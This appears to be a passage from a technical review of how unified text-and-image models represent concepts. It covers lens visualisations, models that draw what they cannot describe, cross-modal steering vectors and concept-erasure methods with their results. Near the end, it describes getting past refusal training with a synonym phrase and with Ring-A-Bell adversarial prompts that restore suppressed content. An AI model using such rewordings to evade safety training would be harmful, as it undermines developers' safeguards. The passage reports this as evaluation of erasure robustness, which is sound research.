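| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Diffusion | 15 | 8 of 12 |

Swapping the labels at random would give about 6 to 7.5 words out of 20, so all six models did better than chance on double meanings. Six questions are too few to say much about unnamed objects in Janus-Pro.

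The last column may also overstate the lens's success. On a larger set of new questions, images made with the lens showed the unnamed object in only 33 of 104 cases across BAGEL, Show-o2 and SenseNova-U1, even though a case counted as a success if any of several layers worked. The three vision-language models that judged the images had more wrong answers to choose from in that test. Still, images made from the word "animal" alone, without its vector from the question, succeeded in only 3 of the 104 cases, so the context clearly matters. The larger test did not include Liquid or Janus-Pro.

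The two models that write codes also differ in which tokens show the object. In Liquid, from layer 22 on, tokens after the description show it in 10 or 11 of the 13 questions, mostly at the question mark and the tokens that format the chat. In Janus-Pro, later tokens show it in at most one of six questions.

All these vectors come from text. The model uses image codes only afterwards, when it generates the image, so the V-Lens doesn't show which codes stand for an elephant, the question that CORTEX addressed. It also doesn't show that a photograph of an elephant would produce a similar vector. The generator may also fill in details that the vector lacks. For example, a vector that meant only "huge grey African animal" would probably produce an elephant too.

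A model's failure to draw something is weak evidence that it lacks the relevant information. For example, after "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", BAGEL usually correctly identifies what "it" refers to. But across 20 pairs of such texts, the model's vector for "it" never produced the right object for both texts in a pair.

Colours gave a similar result in the four diffusion-based models. None of them reliably drew an object in the right colour from the vector at "it" alone, for example after a text about a car painted red. In Show-o2, combining that vector with the one at the colour word worked for 5 of 8 new pairs of texts. Information about the colour might stay in the vector at the colour word, or the generator might be unable to draw both the object and its colour from one vector.

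#### Does the model use what the lens draws?

The team tested this only in diffusion-based models. They trained small additions to Show-o2 so that the vector for a slice of bread would produce a picture of brown toast if someone in the story toasted it, and of white bread if nobody did. The model then correctly answered 33 to 48 of 80 questions about such stories, depending on the training run, up from 29. Training on pictures of the wrong state left the score at 27 or 28. But in HunyuanImage-3.0, wrong pictures helped almost as much as right ones, so the benefit there may have little to do with what the pictures showed.

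With a second set of 56 stories, the team copied the trained vectors for the subject into the original Show-o2, and its correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. These vectors therefore affect the answer. But because the swap replaced the whole vectors, it can't show that the part visible in the picture is the part that affects the answer.

### Faces that a model can draw but not describe

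In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) taught two unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw new things and then asked the models about them in words. Harmon is the smaller model and draws with continuous image vectors instead of codes. The team trained only the language model at the centre of each and froze the parts that encode and decode images, so anything new had to be stored in the same network that writes text.

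The first dataset had 600 artificial portraits, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. Each portrait had an invented name. After training, the models could draw a person from the name, mostly with the right features. When asked to choose the same features from a list, they were only about a third as accurate and barely beat guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time on average.

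The team used the second dataset to test whether the models had just memorised pictures. It had 840 simple images, described with made-up words for the shape, its position, the background colour and the background pattern. The team trained the models on 672 combinations and held back the other 168. Both models drew the unseen combinations accurately, so they must have learned what each word meant.

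The models still couldn't explain the words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked what the word for a position meant, it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. For shapes, it was right about 23% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Open-ended questions would probably have been harder, because multiple choice allows lucky guesses. The team also discarded answers that made no sense, which inflates Harmon's score in particular.

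This doesn't necessarily mean that the models have separate concepts for drawing and describing. The training examples went from a name to an image, never to a description. Aerni and colleagues compare the failure to the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Janus-Pro could have learned to go straight from a name to the codes for blue hair without activating whatever it uses for the word "blue". It might then have a shared concept of blue hair that the new name reaches only when the model draws.

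The team found a similar gap in ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, using nine famous film posters. Its drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, compared with 45% for its written descriptions. The comparison slightly favours drawing, because the researchers kept the most accurate picture when the interface offered several. OpenAI has not disclosed how the system generates images, so the result is little evidence of where the difference arises.

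Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for such gaps in ordinary scenes. They listed the objects, attributes and relations in 2,000 photographs, more than 31,000 facts in all. Each model answered questions about the photograph and also generated an image from a description of the same facts. Good scores on either task did not reliably predict how well the two agreed on individual facts. But a model can represent "behind the bench" correctly and still be unable to draw it, so a disagreement doesn't prove that it has two concepts. To find out whether the two tasks share anything inside the model, researchers have to intervene on it.

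### Directions that steer both words and pictures

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a direction found in text also changes images, and whether one found in images also changes text. It uses UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which each write text and image codes with a single network. UniAR's image codes come from an encoder aligned with language. The paper describes the other two tokenizers as trained to reconstruct pixels, but Emu3.5's was also trained to match SigLIP's features, so Liquid is the only clear test of pure reconstruction codes.

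For each concept, the team made 100 pairs of texts and 100 pairs of images that differed in one property. A text pair might be "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". For images, an editing model made the person in a picture happier in one copy and sadder in the other. The team represented each text by the vector at its last word and each image by the average vector over all its tokens. The steering vector is the average difference between the two members of a pair, scaled to length 1. The team added a multiple of it to every token the model generated, in a block of four or eight layers. A language model compared the steered output with the original and judged which one showed more of the concept.

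Recovery is the score of a vector taken from the other medium, divided by the score of one taken from the same medium. If a vector from text scores 0.6 on images and one from images scores 0.8, the recovery is 0.75. The table averages recovery over the three models and all the layers tested, for five of the eight concepts.

| Concept | From text to images | From images to text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
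| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average of all eight | 0.94 | 0.62 |

In UniAR's middle layers, average recovery was 84% for images and 74% for text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, vectors from text steered images better than vectors from images did, with average recoveries of 110% and 120%. These recoveries overstate the result because the vectors from images were weak, scoring only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid at the middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Averaging over hundreds of image tokens may blur a property that only some of them carry. Vectors from images steered text well only in the late layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, where recovery reached 87% and 91%.

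Some vectors for concepts that belong mainly to one medium also had sensible effects in the other. In UniAR, a direction derived from formal and colloquial sentences changed people's clothes in pictures, and one derived from blurred and sharp pictures changed how detailed the text was. Associations could explain this, since formal language often appears alongside formal dress. Even so, the model has evidently connected the two in a way that affects both text and pictures.

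#### How separate vectors can share a direction

These results are compatible with the separation of image and text vectors in Chameleon, where image content reaches the text mainly through [EOI]. Two groups of vectors can be far apart and still vary in the same direction. Suppose happy and sad texts are at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and happy and sad images are at (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The two groups are 20 units apart, but going from sad to happy means adding (0, 2) in both.

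UniAR partly fits this pattern. In its middle layers, the average vector for happy images is over ten times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad images. Yet the happy-sad directions for images and sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.47, whereas random directions would have one within about 0.03 of zero.

Alignment only partly explains why vectors transfer. In Emu3.5, the directions from text and from images are nearly at right angles for every concept except colour, but many vectors still transfer. Across all three models, the correlation between alignment and recovery is only moderate (0.38).

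None of the eight concepts is an object's identity, so the study doesn't show that one direction could turn a dog into a cat in both text and pictures. The vectors also act on every generated token, so they can't change just one object.

Given that limit, the steering results are compatible with *Modal Aphasia*. Steering uses properties that appeared many times in the models' training data, in both text and images, while Aerni and colleagues trained models on a new link in one direction. Zeng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which facts edited through text mostly failed to appear in generated images. Perhaps unified models share general properties between text and images more readily than particular facts.

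### Erasing a concept from a generator

Developers sometimes want a generator to stop drawing something altogether, such as nudity or a company's logo. Concept erasure does this by changing the model's weights. Most methods were designed for diffusion models, and a common recipe uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. Applied to a generator of discrete codes, it would compute a target for each code:

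z_target = z(no prompt) − η · (z(concept) − z(no prompt))

Here z is the list of scores the teacher gives to the possible next codes, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the only codes are red and grey. With the prompt "Coca-Cola logo" their scores are 3 and 1, and without a prompt they are 2 and 2. With η = 2, the target scores are 0 for red and 4 for grey. The probability of red falls from 88% to about 2%, and the edited model learns to match these new probabilities.

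#### Why diffusion methods need changing

The recipe fails when the two sets of scores come from separately drawn pictures. The 200th code might show part of a can in one picture and sky in the other, so the difference between their scores would have little to do with the logo. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) solves this by computing both sets of scores for the same partly drawn picture. Without this step, training ruined Liquid's images before it removed the logo.

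A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, but a model that generates codes in sequence can't revise earlier ones, so a bad code affects all the later ones. The same happens in next-scale generators, which draw a coarse picture first and then add finer layers of codes. *Closing the Safety Gap* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that errors accumulated across scales until the image collapsed. Its VARE framework prevents this by giving the model codes from a harmless picture as context during training. The full method, S-VARE, also skips codes that are already nearly right and penalises changes to the model's output for harmless prompts.

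Most codes in a picture have nothing to do with the unwanted concept, and changing them all damages other images. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds up the loss over stretches of codes and ignores stretches where it is small. Several codes can also produce nearly the same patch, so Obliviate trains on the probabilities of all the codes instead of a single correct code. After the removal of nudity, Liquid's FID (lower is better) was 15.4 with the full probabilities and 23.2 with the single-code version, compared with 14.2 originally.

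Different wordings of a concept also make it harder to erase. In Janus-Pro, a language model interprets the prompt and treats related words so differently that "naked" still produced the concept after a method for diffusion models was used to erase "nudity". Fan and colleagues therefore train on many descriptions of the concept.

#### How much the methods remove

The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still detected the concept. Shakibania and colleagues calculated Obliviate's FID values on a different set of images, so they can't be compared with those of the other two methods.

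| Method | Model | Concept | Detected before | Detected after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | Janus-Pro | Church | 100 | 11 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| EAR | Janus-Pro | Van Gogh's style | 100 | 8 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| EAR | Janus-Pro | Nudity | 58 | 25 | 25.4 | 50.4 |
| S-VARE | Infinity-2B | Church | 94.2 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Obliviate | Liquid | Coca-Cola | 94.6 | 5.2 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
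| Obliviate | Emu3-Gen | Coca-Cola | 98.7 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| Obliviate | Janus-Pro | Coca-Cola | 87.8 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Obliviate | Liquid | Gore | 87.7 | 39.1 | 14.2 | 16.8 |
| Obliviate | Janus-Pro | Gore | 94.7 | 77.8 | 12.4 | 14.2 |

Removing nudity with EAR nearly doubled the FID, which is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' description of the loss of image quality as moderate. Obliviate damages Janus-Pro much less than EAR does and usually removes more of the target concept, but it largely fails to remove gore from that model. This may be because gore can take many forms, whereas a logo is a compact visual pattern.

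S-VARE is the most precise in tests on objects. When Zhong and colleagues erased ten classes one at a time, average accuracy fell from 77.9% to 2.5% for the erased class but only to 76.9% for the others. One diffusion method they adapted for comparison removed churches equally well but cut accuracy on other objects from 76% to 50%. S-VARE was less precise with nudity. It reduced the number of exposed intimate body parts that a detector found from 158 to 5, but also reduced the number of ordinary ones, such as feet, from 112 to 57.

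Erasing several concepts together is harder. When Obliviate erased one or two object classes from Janus-Pro, average detection fell to zero, but when it erased five, average detection was 48%. The model's score on a general test of prompt following also fell from 79 to about 74 or 75.

#### What erasure leaves in place

A model that no longer draws churches might have lost its concept of a church, lost the link from the word "church" to that concept, or learned to draw a field whenever the word appears. All three would lower the detection rate. Erasure trains the model until its output changes, without identifying which vectors or weights held the concept. Fan and colleagues got the best results by training five layers, but they chose that number by comparing how much each option removed and damaged. Those layers are where training works well, which may not be where the model stores the concept.

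The results of erasure depend on the wording used in training, which suggests that erasure can act mainly on the link between words and the visual concept. When Shakibania and colleagues trained Emu3-Gen to erase the Coca-Cola logo using the phrase "Coca-Cola logo", detection of the logo fell to 4%. Detection was still 91% when they used a detailed description of the logo's white lettering on a red background, even though it included the brand name. For nudity, the detailed description worked better than the short phrase.

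Aerni and colleagues built an example where the link is clearly the problem. They taught Janus-Pro that "secondary balance units" meant feet, then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of ordinary requests for these pictures but only 24% of those that used the unusual phrase. It could still draw feet when the team made it skip straight to drawing. The experiment used refusal training rather than erasure, but it shows how a model can stop responding to a concept's usual name and keep the ability to draw it.

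Obliviate does better against indirect requests. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to bring back suppressed content, it cut the rate of nudity detected in Liquid's images from 92% to 3%. This is good evidence that the erasure covers more than one phrase. However, the prompts weren't tailored to the edited model, and Shakibania and colleagues leave attacks that adapt to it for future work.

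The most informative test for a unified model would be to stop it from generating images of a concept and check whether it can still recognise that concept in photographs. After Obliviate removed object classes such as tench, a kind of fish, from the images Janus-Pro generates, the model's score on POPE barely changed, from 87.8 to about 87.5. But POPE's questions are mostly about everyday objects, so a model could score well without recognising a tench. Liquid would be a better model to test than Janus-Pro because it uses the same codes to read and generate images. If Liquid could no longer generate a tench but could still identify one in a photograph, the erasure would have left at least part of the concept intact.
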